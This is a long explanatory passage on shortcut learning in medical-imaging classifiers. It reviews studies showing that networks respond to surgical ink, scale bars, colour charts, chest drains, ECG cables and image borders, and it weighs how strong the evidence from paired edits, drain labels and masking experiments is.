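The audit's evidence about COVID-Net itself is indirect. Researchers can use a rebuilt model to show that a common method produces shortcuts, and the case is stronger when hundreds of variants behave similarly. But they can't use it to show that a particular published model responded to a marker, because that model had its own design, training images and random starting point. Testing that would require running edited X-rays through the original model. Neither the Allen School's nor Physics World's account of the audit included a response from COVID-Net's developers.

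### Later checks of the same datasets

A 2023 study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, examined the data instead of the detectors. Its "detectives" are networks that each test for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, that shortcut is available to any model trained on the dataset. The study found that positive and negative images in COVIDx differed in both sharpness and contrast. It found neither difference in three collections curated by medical professionals, one from a single American health system and two from several institutions each.

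One of those three was BIMCV, the Valencian project that had supplied the positive images for the 2020 audit. The apparent contradiction probably comes from the choice of negatives. The 2023 study compared positive and negative images within BIMCV, while the audit took its negatives from PadChest. The same COVID-19 films can therefore be reasonable training data with one set of controls and almost useless with another. In Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek advised that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. That removes the perfect link between source and diagnosis, but sicker patients may still have more bedside films within each hospital, and a model trained to detect differences in sharpness or contrast would not necessarily find that.

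## The same skin lesion with and without ink or a ruler

The COVID-19 audit showed that swapping laterality markers could change a detector's output, but only on a handful of existing X-rays. This kind of test is much easier with skin. A researcher can photograph a mole, draw on the skin beside it and photograph it again. Both images show the same mole with the same diagnosis, so if a classifier gives the second image a much higher score, the ink is almost certainly the cause.

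Comparing images of the same lesion with and without ink rules out more alternative explanations than most other designs. The patient is identical in both images, whereas matched controls are alike only in the recorded variables. The researcher decides which image has the ink, so the ink can't reflect a doctor's suspicion. A change in the model's score shows that the model uses the ink, not just that the image contains it.

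The two images must still differ only in the ink or ruler. The light may change slightly between photographs, or the lens may press harder on the skin. Pasting the ink or ruler into a copy of the first photograph avoids these changes, but a pasted object may not look like a real one, and the network may respond to the difference. Julia Winkler and her colleagues used real ink in one study and pasted scale bars in another.

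### Ink beside the mole

Surgeons often outline a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a purple dye, before they cut it out. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested how the dye affected a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. The network was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, close-ups taken through a magnifying skin lens. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas and 107 benign moles (nevi), first without ink and then with it. They made a third set by manually cropping the ink out of the marked images.

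| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | False alarms (of 107) | Alarms that were melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% (79–99.2%) | 84.1% (76.0–89.8%) | 0.969 | 17 | 22 of 39 |
| Marked | 100% (85.7–100%) | 45.8% (36.7–55.2%) | 0.922 | 58 | 23 of 81 |
| Cropped | 100% (85.7–100%) | 97.2% (92.1–99.0%) | 0.993 | 3 | 23 of 26 |

The paper reports the percentages, and the counts in the last two columns are calculated from them. Ink raised the false-positive rate from 15.9% to 54.2% (P < 0.001). At least 41 moles that the network had classified as benign without ink became false positives when ink was drawn beside them. Sensitivity also rose, but the network detected only one more melanoma.

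The AUC fell much less than the specificity, so a study that reported only the AUC would have made the problem look minor. The 23 melanomas and 107 moles make 2,461 pairs of one melanoma and one mole. The network scored the mole higher in about 76 of these pairs without ink and about 192 with it. So the ink raised most scores, including those of melanomas, but changed their order only moderately. If a clinic marked every lesion, it could recover much of the lost specificity by choosing a higher threshold. But clinics mark only some lesions, and a threshold high enough for those might miss melanomas among the rest.

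The network could recognise lesions well, scoring 0.969 on images without ink, whereas the hip-fracture model fell to chance once its controls were matched. Even a network that is good at recognising a disease can give the wrong answer when an irrelevant mark appears in the image.

The cropped images produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the unmarked images. Ink can't explain that difference, because neither set contained any. Something else around the moles may have been raising the scores, or the network may have worked better when the lesion filled more of the frame. Because cropping changes several things at once, comparing the marked and unmarked sets is a fairer way to judge the effect of ink.

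#### Where the association could have come from

Winkler and colleagues suggested that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images. In ordinary care, doctors remove the lesions that worry them and mark them first, so clinical photographs tend to show more ink around melanomas than around harmless moles. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a study of a network that separates early melanomas from invasive ones, mentions a similar risk that doctors might be more likely to outline thicker, more suspicious-looking tumours. Its researchers kept images with ink but thought the problem was probably smaller in their data because every lesion needed removal.

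The paired test measures how the ink changed the network's score but does not explain why. The network may have learned to associate ink with melanoma from marked training images, or it may respond to ink because ink resembles disease. Dermatologists treat a blue-white haze over a mole as a possible sign of melanoma, so a network that had correctly learned to look for blue might respond to blue-violet dye even if it had never seen a marked melanoma. The heat maps in the study linked the false alarms to the blue markings, which fits either explanation. Counting the markings in the training images would help to decide between them.

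If the usual explanation is right, and models associate ink with melanoma because doctors tend to mark suspicious moles, the doctor also risks counting the same evidence twice, first when outlining the mole and again when reading the model's score.

### Six scale bars

Many dermoscopic images include a scale bar for judging the size of a lesion, and its design varies by manufacturer. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) pasted each of six manufacturers' bars onto copies of the same 130 lesion images, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas. With the originals, this made seven sets. They ran all 910 images through the German product Moleanalyzer-pro (FotoFinder Systems), whose network had by then been trained on more than 150,000 images.

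Without a bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953. Four of the six bars significantly lowered the specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%. The network mistook 13 of the 107 harmless moles for melanomas without a bar, and between 60 and all 107 with one of these four.

Sensitivity changed little, ranging from 87.0% to 95.7% (20 to 22 of the 23 melanomas). This is not very reassuring, because a network that flags nearly everything will catch nearly every melanoma. Even with the bar that turned all 107 moles into false alarms, the network missed at least one melanoma.

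Two of the bars also lowered the AUC significantly, one of them to 0.520, barely better than guessing. Adding the same amount to every score would have left the AUC at 0.953, so this bar must have raised some lesions' scores far more than others. Changing the threshold could not correct this. The other two harmful bars had no significant effect on the AUC, so they seem to have acted more like the ink, raising most scores by similar amounts.

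Two of the six scale bars had no significant effect on specificity, so the design of the bar evidently mattered, not just the presence of a foreign object. Some designs may have come mostly from clinics that contributed many melanomas to the training data, in which case the bar would work like the laterality marker in the pneumonia study. The ink's effect could be due to its resemblance to a blue haze, but that explanation doesn't apply to scale bars, which don't look like anything on a patient's skin.

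Winkler and colleagues found no significant difference between pasted rulers and real ones, as Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) note in their work on removing such biases from melanoma classifiers. This answers much of the objection that the network was responding to the pasting rather than to the bars, though a small comparison could miss a modest difference. The two bars that did little harm were also pasted, which further suggests that the network wasn't responding to the pasting itself.

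### Twenty-three melanomas and one product

Both studies are much more informative about false alarms than about missed cancers. With 23 melanomas, each one accounts for 4.3 percentage points of sensitivity, and the confidence interval for sensitivity on images without scale bars runs from 67.9% to 95.5%. If scale bars made the network miss one more melanoma in every ten, the effect could easily have gone undetected. The changes in specificity were very large and were measured on 107 moles, so chance is very unlikely to explain them.

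The two studies aren't independent either. They have the same numbers of moles and melanomas and the same trial registration, so they probably used the same lesions. Both tested versions of one commercial product, which failed in both studies despite regulatory approval. Without any added object, its sensitivity was 95.7% in the first study and 87.0% in the second. That is a difference of only two melanomas, but a new version of a product may need its own test.

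Other networks may respond more weakly, or in the opposite direction, because the response presumably depends on the training images. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tested their own networks on the same paired ink images and reported reasonably reducing the biases from both ink and rulers. Their networks must have had some bias to reduce, which is modest evidence that the problem extends beyond one manufacturer.

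### The model that learned rulers

The best-known story about shortcuts in skin images is about a different model and has much less evidence. In 2017, Esteva and colleagues at Stanford University published a network trained on about 130,000 images of skin conditions. According to Fortune (2017), it could identify skin cancer about as well as a human doctor. In the story, the researchers later found that the network had learned to recognise rulers, because dermatologists had measured the cancers. Some people who tell the story go further and call the network a ruler detector.

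Writers usually trace the ruler problem to Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a three-page reply to two letters about such tools. Co-author Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist, had already described it to The Daily Beast, apparently in 2017. He explained that dermatologists tend to use a ruler only when a lesion worries them. Images with rulers were therefore more likely to show cancer, and the algorithm was more likely to call the lesions in them malignant.

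Novoa had worked on the model, so his account deserves some weight. But the article doesn't report how many images had rulers, how many of those showed cancer, or how much a ruler changed the score. The Stanford team measured and published the network's accuracy against that of dermatologists, and its members only mentioned the rulers afterwards.

A network that ignored rulers completely could still be "more likely" to label a lesion malignant when a ruler was present. Suppose 60% of the lesions photographed with a ruler are malignant, compared with 20% of the others. A perfect classifier that used only the lesion would label 60% of the ruler images malignant and 20% of the rest. To find out whether the ruler itself mattered, someone would have to add a ruler to an image or remove one, then run the network again.

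The scale-bar study did this, but with a different network and a different kind of image. Its results make the Stanford account more plausible but don't confirm it. They also don't support the stronger claim that the Stanford network detected rulers instead of cancer, because the commercial network detected melanomas well in images without a bar, and the Stanford network may have too.

The direction of the effect can also vary. In the public skin images that *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) examined, ruler marks tended to appear with benign lesions, the reverse of what Novoa described. A network trained on those images could learn to treat a ruler as a sign that a lesion is benign.

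### Colour charts and black frames

A mark that makes a lesion seem benign is more dangerous than ink because it can cause a model to miss a cancer. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) examines one such mark, the coloured oval patches used to calibrate colour. They appear in some images in the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), the main public source of dermoscopic images. In the study's data, the patches appeared in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

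A rule based only on whether a chart is present would have an AUC of 0.73, by the formula used earlier for ranking by hospital. It would classify every image with a chart correctly but could not tell the remaining 12,831 images apart. A network trained on the archive therefore benefits from using the chart when one is present, but still has to learn something about lesions to classify the rest.

Nauta and colleagues trained a standard network, VGG16, and then edited its test images. They cut charts out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They also removed charts from benign images and filled the gaps with artificial skin, using a program that predicts missing pixels from their surroundings. Earlier researchers had instead covered parts of an image with grey or black shapes. A network has usually seen no such shapes in training, so its output may change because of the shape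 itself rather than the loss of what it covers.

Artificial skin could cause the same problem if it looked wrong. To test for this, the researchers filled random ovals with artificial skin in images that had never contained a chart, then compared the network's output before and after. A change in the prediction would mean that the editing itself had an effect. The random patches in the COVID-19 audit served the same purpose.

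To measure how much the network relied on charts, they took the average size of the change in its predicted probability *P* over *n* pairs of images:

MAD = (1/*n*) Σ |*P*(edited image) − *P*(original image)|.

In an invented example, adding a chart to images of two melanomas lowers the predicted probability of cancer from 0.90 to 0.60 for the first and from 0.55 to 0.45 for the second. The average change is 0.20, but with a threshold of 0.5 only the second patient's diagnosis changes, although the first had the larger fall. The average also counts rises and falls alike. Nauta and colleagues therefore also recorded what share of the predictions fell and what share crossed the threshold.

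The researchers found that the network based its benign predictions partly on the chart, and that pasting charts into malignant images made it misdiagnose significantly more of them. As in the hip-fracture study, however, they adapted only the network's final layers to skin images, which may have made it rely on the chart more than a fully trained network would.

Black frames and dark corners appear when the round view through a dermoscope doesn't fill the rectangular picture. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* reports frames in about 26% of malignant images and 5% of benign ones. Knowing only whether an image has a frame would give an AUC of about 0.61, so frames alone are a weak predictor of malignancy across the collection. Yet the paper found that inserting a frame into images a network had classified as benign changed almost all of those predictions to malignant.

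That response is stronger than the data justify. A frame is about five times as common on malignant lesions, so it should multiply the odds of cancer by about five. This would raise a mole's probability of cancer from 5% to about 21%, still well below the 0.5 threshold for a positive result. Either the network gave frames far too much weight, or the inserted frames differed from real ones in a way that affected its output, for instance by being blacker or covering more of the skin. In both cases, the AUC of a cue alone is a poor guide to how much that cue can change one patient's result.

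Hairs and bubbles in the gel under the lens are harder to test this way because they often lie across the lesion. An added hair may hide part of the mole, and the score could then change because real evidence is missing from the image. Nauta and colleagues had the same problem when some of their pasted charts overlapped the lesion. They removed those images by hand, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images, and found no significant difference when they put them back.

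## Chest drains labelled by hand

A chest drain is harder to add convincingly to an image than ink or a ruler, because the tube crosses the lung and can cover signs of disease. The main studies of drains therefore use unedited X-rays. Someone labels each film for whether it shows a drain, and the researchers report the model's performance separately for films with and without one.

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It can kill if untreated, and a drain treats it by letting the air out. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) report in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* that films showing a pneumothorax at their Munich hospital waited an average of 90 minutes for a report, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one. Software could help by moving untreated cases to the front of the queue, but if it relied on recognising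 drains, it would move up patients whom doctors had already treated.

### Looking through the missed cases

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines disease labels that cover several kinds of case, where a good average can hide poor performance on one kind. For the study, a radiologist reviewed the false alarms and missed cases of the CheXNet version that Zech had rebuilt on the NIH images. Many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain.

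Oakden-Rayner, a board-certified radiologist, then labelled which pneumothorax films in the test set showed drains. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), which later used the labels, reports that they covered 1,592 images. The model's AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the overall AUC mostly described treated patients.

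The team also reports that 0.90 of alarms were correct for cases with drains and 0.60 for those without. This comparison is weaker than it looks because both figures probably include the same false alarms, as only films with a pneumothorax had drain labels. The larger group would then score higher even if the model caught the same share of both groups. With four times as many drained cases as undrained ones, a score of 0.60 for undrained cases would imply 0.86 for drained ones.

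The difference in AUC doesn't have this problem, but it could arise because undrained pneumothoraces are harder to see. In the same paper, the Adelaide hip-fracture model detected 90.0% of subtle fractures, compared with 98.1% of all fractures, and no one attributes that gap to a shortcut.

### Which films to compare

The AUC also depends on the films without a pneumothorax, because it compares each of them with each film that shows one. Some patients without a pneumothorax have a drain too, for example because it has already removed the air. Relying on drains helps or hurts a model's AUC only in pairs where one film has a drain and the other doesn't.

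| Film with pneumothorax | Film without pneumothorax | Effect of relying on the drain |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | No drain | Helps |
| Drain | Drain | None |
| No drain | No drain | None |
| No drain | Drain | Misleads |

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, compared the first and third kinds of pair. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled CheXpert films independently, then discussed their disagreements and discarded any film they couldn't agree on. They continued until they had 300 pneumothorax films with drains. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 on up to 24,000 other CheXpert films, then tested it on CheXpert films and on a set of NIH films that Oakden-Rayner had labelled. Each test had 300 films with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain.

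| Pneumothorax films in the test | AUC on CheXpert (internal) | AUC on NIH (external) |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The model performed better on films with drains at every training set size. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 films narrowed the internal gap only from 0.104 to 0.080.

### Why an external test can miss the drain

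The gap between drained and undrained cases was almost twice as wide at the NIH as on CheXpert. The model's advantage over chance fell by about 10% on drained cases at the new hospital and by 42% on undrained ones. The model's use of drains seems to have transferred better than its ability to recognise a collapsed lung. The scores varied between training runs, with standard deviations of about 0.03 at the NIH, so these percentages are rough.

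If a developer's external cases all had drains, the AUC would be 0.811, almost the same as the mixed internal score of 0.810. The developer could conclude that the model worked equally well at the new hospital, although its AUC for untreated patients there was only 0.655. Drains still work as a cue at the new hospital because doctors everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax.

Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues ran a larger external test in Munich, reported in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* (2020). They tested CheXNet and another algorithm on 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, including 1,652 with a pneumothorax. Two medical students labelled the drains and measured the pneumothoraces, and a trainee radiologist reviewed the doubtful X-rays. Drains were present in 73% of patients with a pneumothorax on one side and 13% of controls. By the formula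 for ranking by hospital, a rule based only on whether a drain was present would have an AUC of 0.80, higher than CheXNet's 0.765 and the other algorithm's 0.704 for the same patients.

### Whether treated pneumothoraces are easier to see

Doctors can leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself, so the treated ones may have been larger and easier to detect. But a drain shrinks a pneumothorax, so a treated one may be small by the time of the X-ray. The Munich researchers recorded the width of the gap between the lung and the chest wall, which makes it possible to check for a difference in size.

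In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) report CheXNet's results by size for the fourth kind of pair, which compares undrained cases with drained controls.

| Width of gap | Cases with a drain | AUC, undrained cases against drained controls |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 72% | 0.593 (0.542–0.644) |
| 1–2 cm | 76% | 0.483 (0.418–0.548) |
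| Over 2 cm | 72% | 0.550 (0.495–0.605) |

In Munich, drains were about equally common at every pneumothorax size, so treated cases were not noticeably larger than untreated ones. Among pneumothoraces wider than 2 cm, CheXNet had an AUC of 0.875 when the cases had drains and the controls didn't, but only 0.550 when the controls had drains and the cases didn't. Size can explain very little of that difference, although cases in this category could still vary somewhat in size because it has no upper limit.

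Rueckel and colleagues describe the algorithms' ability to detect undrained cases among drained controls as "completely eliminated". That is true of this comparison, but CheXNet could still tell cases from controls better than chance when both films had a drain or neither did. The combined AUC for those pairs can be calculated from the published figures, because the overall AUC is an average over the four kinds of pair. For pneumothoraces wider than 2 cm, it is about 0.74. CheXNet therefore detected something besides the drain, but a drain on only the control film was enough to cancel it out.

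Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 upright X-rays from the emergency unit, none of which showed tubes or other foreign material. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719. The combined judgement of three radiology trainees had an AUC of 0.964, and that of trainees in other specialties had 0.837, so people could evidently see undrained pneumothoraces on these X-rays. But senior radiologists made the reference diagnoses from the same X-rays, so the test left out any pneumothorax they couldn't see.

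Running different models on the same images is another way to tell whether a model relies on the drain or undrained cases are just harder. Rueckel and colleagues did this in 2021 with 3,062 of the Munich films. One algorithm was trained on pneumothorax films of which fewer than half had the collapsed lung's edge outlined. Its AUC was 0.767 for cases with drains and 0.601 for those without. A later version, trained with outlines on every pneumothorax film, scored 0.892 and 0.831. If undrained cases were just harder, the gap should have been more similar for the two versions, although a better model has less room for a gap. The later version was also trained on images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not be the only reason for the improvement.

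Patients without a pneumothorax provide evidence that doesn't depend on its size. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, had drain labels for 972 CheXpert films, some with a pneumothorax and some without. In both groups, their network gave films with drains a higher probability of pneumothorax. Some of the patients counted as having no pneumothorax may have had a little air left that the report didn't mention, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network used the drain.

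#### A difference between men and women

Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models performed differently for men and women, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. In CheXpert, about half of both men and women with a pneumothorax had a drain. Among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. A rule based on the drain alone would therefore predict pneumothorax better in women, with an AUC of 0.68, than in men, with an AUC of 0.64.

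Olesen and colleagues found that their network's AUC differed significantly between the sexes on the natural mix of patients (P < 0.001), but not when they made drains equally common in men and women (P > 0.1). They concluded that drains caused much of the gap. Without drain labels, a team might have looked for the cause in anatomy, or tried to equalise the scores without finding the cause.

### More labels, and their errors

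Labelling drains takes less expertise than diagnosing disease, so researchers can collect labels fairly cheaply. Cheplygina and colleagues created a public set called NEATX (Non-Expert Annotations of Tubes in X-rays). Two of them, who had no medical training, studied guidelines and then labelled 3,709 NIH films with a pneumothorax. They kept the 3,543 on which both were certain. They also labelled four types of tube on 1,011 PadChest films. Their drain labels on these films agreed with PadChest's own with a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

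In the NEATX labels, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with a pneumothorax have drains, far below the 80% that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported for other films from the same collection. Olesen and colleagues noted the discrepancy and advised caution. The earlier AUCs also suggest that 80% may be too high. If the model ranked both groups against the same controls, an AUC of 0.94 for the 80% of cases with drains and 0.77 for the rest would give 0.91 overall, whereas the reported 0.87 corresponds to drains in about 59% of cases. A lower share would make the overall score less misleading, but it would not remove the gap in AUC between treated and untreated patients.

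In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) used the NEATX labels to test six models that had learned to match X-rays with written reports. To classify an X-ray without training the models further, the researchers compared it with the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings" and converted the two similarities into a probability. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

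Five of the six models did better on films with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. The exception was CXR-CLIP, whose AUC for pneumothorax on another collection was only 0.45, so its performance had little room to fall on films without drains. Training on reports evidently does not stop models from relying on drains. A report on a treated patient may well mention the drain, so the text could strengthen the link between drains and pneumothorax, although the study did not test this.

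NEATX has drain labels only for films with a pneumothorax. Sourget and colleagues trained a network on those labels and used it to detect drains in the other films. The network marked a drain on 10,494 of the 22,931 test films without a pneumothorax (46%), according to counts from Pedersen and colleagues. That is two to three times the rate that people found in CheXpert and more than three times the rate in Munich. The network was trained only on patients with a pneumothorax, who often have drains, so it may have marked drains too often in the other films.

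The automatic labels also missed some drains. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Five images are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that the automatic labels need checking. Random mistakes would mix images with and without drains, which would usually make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

The choice of controls can have a similar effect. Their layer-by-layer study of MedCLIP, one of the six models, found AUCs of only 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, it seems to have compared drained cases with drained controls, so recognising a drain would not help the model tell them apart.

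### ECG leads, pacemakers and metal implants

Other equipment also shows that staff were worried about a patient. Olesen and colleagues found a possible example in atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. They grouped the films by their network's internal features and noticed that the groups with the largest and smallest errors differed in how many films showed heart monitor (ECG) cables. They then labelled 100 random films from each of these groups.

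| | Films with ECG cables, largest errors | Films with ECG cables, smallest errors |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

The network did well on diseased patients with cables and on healthy patients without them, as it would if it treated the cables as a sign of disease. But these were the extreme groups, so the percentages don't show how much a cable changes a typical patient's score. Patients on a heart monitor may also be positioned differently or have other illnesses, and no one had matched the groups for either.

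The evidence for pacemakers is thinner. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that "wiring" was one of the concepts a model used most to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. The films that best matched this concept showed pacemaker wires and ECG leads. The paper calls this an obvious shortcut. That seems right for ECG leads, but someone with a pacemaker has a heart condition, so whether the film counts as normal depends on how the label is defined.

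Metal implants in bone X-rays are a similar case to chest drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model on MURA, a collection labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", and found an AUC of 0.98 for films with metal hardware, compared with 0.91 overall and 0.76 for worn joints. MURA counted hardware as abnormal, so a model that detected it was doing its task. The high score would still mislead a doctor who wanted help with worn joints.

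### Cues that no one labels

Labelling can reveal only the cues that someone thinks to label. *Mask of Truth* notes that methods for detecting bias often examine one type at a time and rely on knowing about it beforehand. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) similarly objects to comparing groups by recorded attributes, because the records may not include the image property that causes the errors.

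Reviewing errors first, as the radiologist did with CheXNet, reduces the need to guess, but the reviewer still has to notice a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried clustering, in which a program groups films with similar internal features without any information about what the films show. They selected two pneumothorax clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the films in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error one, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed them. The same procedure failed on the bone X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, even though the model performed very differently on films with hardware than it did on average.

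## Images with the diseased region removed

Masking, which means blacking out part of an image, can detect shortcuts that nobody suspects. Researchers only need to know where the disease should be visible, whereas they have to suspect chest drains before they can label them. If a network can still predict pneumonia from X-rays with the lungs blacked out, something in the rest of the image must predict the label.

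### Chest X-rays without lungs

In *Mask of Truth*, Théo Sourget and four colleagues made five versions of 93,203 frontal X-rays from PadChest. They took software-drawn lung outlines from CheXmask, a public dataset.

| Version | What stays visible |
|---|---|
| Full | The whole film |
| No lungs | Everything outside the lung outlines, including the heart |
| No lungs, boxed | Only what lies outside a rectangle around the lungs |
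| Only lungs | Only what lies inside the outlines |
| Only lungs, boxed | Everything inside the rectangle, including the heart |

The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version to predict five findings, then tested them on all five versions. When the training and test films had the same masking, every version gave good results, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.93 for effusion (fluid around the lungs). With the lungs boxed out, the lowest AUC for any finding was 0.74, for pneumonia.

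Some of this performance could come from the patient's sex and age, since shoulders and soft tissue give clues to both. To test this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to birth year, sex and projection alone. Its AUC was 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.70 for pneumothorax, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.72 for effusion and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The networks without lungs did better on every finding, so the edges of the film seem to contain more information than those three variables. But the baseline is weak because it gives birth year a single weight, so it can't represent a disease that is common in both the young and the old, as pneumothorax is.

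The rest could come from the machine, the lettering or a pacemaker. It could also come from recognising individual patients, if the 80/20 split of images put some patients' films in both parts.

### Signs of disease that a mask leaves behind

A mask that follows the outlines of the lungs leaves some of the anatomy a doctor would use visible. The heart still shows between the lungs, so a network can detect that it is enlarged without using a shortcut. Fluid from an effusion can also lie outside the mask. A rectangular mask hides much more of this anatomy, so high scores on those images are stronger evidence of shortcuts.

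The outline of a blacked-out lung can still show signs of disease, because fluid at the base of a lung can shorten the visible lung and an enlarged heart narrows the lung beside it. Covering the lungs with a rectangle hides this outline, but the rectangle's height and width still depend on the size of the lungs.

The same study shows how much a mask's edge can matter, using 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from the Chákṣu collection. To check for glaucoma, doctors look at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and judge how much of it the central hollow, or cup, takes up. The AUC was 0.68 for full photographs, 0.78 for the disc alone, 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a box covering the disc. These scores are roughly what one would expect if the networks used the disc properly.

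The researchers then enlarged the masks for one diagnosis at a time. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs, the network trained on discs alone separated the two groups perfectly. It had apparently treated a large disc as a sign of glaucoma, although size alone does not indicate the disease. The larger mask also exposes a ring of retina absent from its training images, and the network may have responded to that instead. But the network trained without discs also did better when the black area was larger in the glaucoma photographs, and in that case a larger mask exposes nothing new. A masking test can therefore make a network look sound when its shortcut lies inside the diseased region.

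Glaucoma also damages nerve fibres that run across the retina beyond the disc. *Mask of Truth* mentions an earlier study in which Hemelings and colleagues got good results from photographs without the disc. Their model may well have been detecting real signs of disease. A good score on masked images is evidence of a shortcut only if the mask hides every sign of the disease that a doctor would accept.

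Sourget's team tested what a person could see by giving a radiology resident 75 chest films, three for each combination of finding and image version. The films without lungs contained 35 cases of the five findings, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which the mask had left visible. The networks were evidently using something other than what doctors look for. The result is weaker evidence that the films held no medical signs, because the resident had practised on only ten films, while the networks had trained on tens of thousands. The resident also wasn't told the projection and struggled even with some complete films.

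### Skin without the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) had tried the same approach on skin several years earlier, in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They used 872 images from a teaching atlas and 2,594 from the ISIC archive. They blacked out each lesion but left its silhouette, then hid the silhouette behind a box. Finally, they enlarged every small box to 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299 by 299 image. They trained and tested new networks at each step.

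The AUC fell as more of each image was hidden, but even with the largest boxes it stayed above 0.67 overall, the score of 157 German dermatologists on complete images. Networks that received only black images scored 0.50, which is chance, so the result did not come from a mistake elsewhere in the procedure.

The comparison with dermatologists is loose, because they judged a different set of 100 images. The atlas cases also seem unusually clear. A standard checklist of lesion features had an AUC of 0.917 on them, and Bissoto and colleagues thought the editors had probably picked many of the cases as good teaching examples.

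The boxes also left some information about lesion size. Lesions too large for the standard box had a bigger one, and melanomas tend to be larger than moles. When a lesion was off-centre, part of its box fell outside the picture, so the box also showed the lesion's position. The remaining skin could show age or sun damage, both of which are linked to melanoma. The researchers thought it unlikely that medically useful information remained and attributed the result to artefacts of how the images were taken, but they left identifying those artefacts to later work.

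Networks trained on the archive and tested on the atlas scored lower but followed the same pattern. The researchers suggested that the two collections might share a bias. If so, testing on the atlas would not expose it.

In a further experiment, networks received maps of the features dermatologists look for, such as streaks and globules. They did worse than the networks that saw only the skin around the lesion. This shows how much useful information the surrounding skin contained, though the features may still be useful, since the maps were coarse.

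### COVID-19 films without lungs

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, used masking to test the data used for COVID-19 detectors, whose positive images mostly came from a single collection. They combined the 144 frontal films then in that collection with films from the NIH and CheXpert datasets and a set of children's X-rays. They shrank each film until its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the centre with a 300-by-300-pixel black square. Then they trained AlexNet, an older network, to identify which collection each film came from.

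The AUC was above 0.92 for every pair of collections and 0.999 for three pairs. The network matched 88 of the 144 COVID-19 films to the correct collection. These films were the hardest to match, perhaps because doctors all over the world had contributed them.

They then trained networks on covered films to separate COVID-19 from two of the other collections and used the third for testing. The AUC was 0.68 with the NIH films held out and 0.62 with CheXpert held out. With the children's films held out, it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how they had grouped the COVID-19 films. The children's films looked unlike either set of training negatives, and the networks labelled nearly everything as COVID-19. Holding out one source of negatives therefore removed much of the advantage but did not produce a fair test.

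Maguolo and Nanni recommended that every result on the COVID-19 collection come with a baseline showing how well a network can identify each image's source. Such a baseline can discredit a high score, but like the hospital-identification test in the pneumonia study, it can't prove that the detector used the source. Haynes and colleagues later found in *Mask of Truth* that COVID-19 classifiers could still separate healthy from unhealthy films with the lungs removed, especially when the classifiers had not been pretrained on a related task.

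### Whether a network uses the border when it can see the lungs

Most of the results so far come from networks trained on masked images, where the network has to use whatever remains. A network trained on complete films might ignore the border because the lungs are more useful. Its behaviour matters more because a hospital would use a network trained on complete films.

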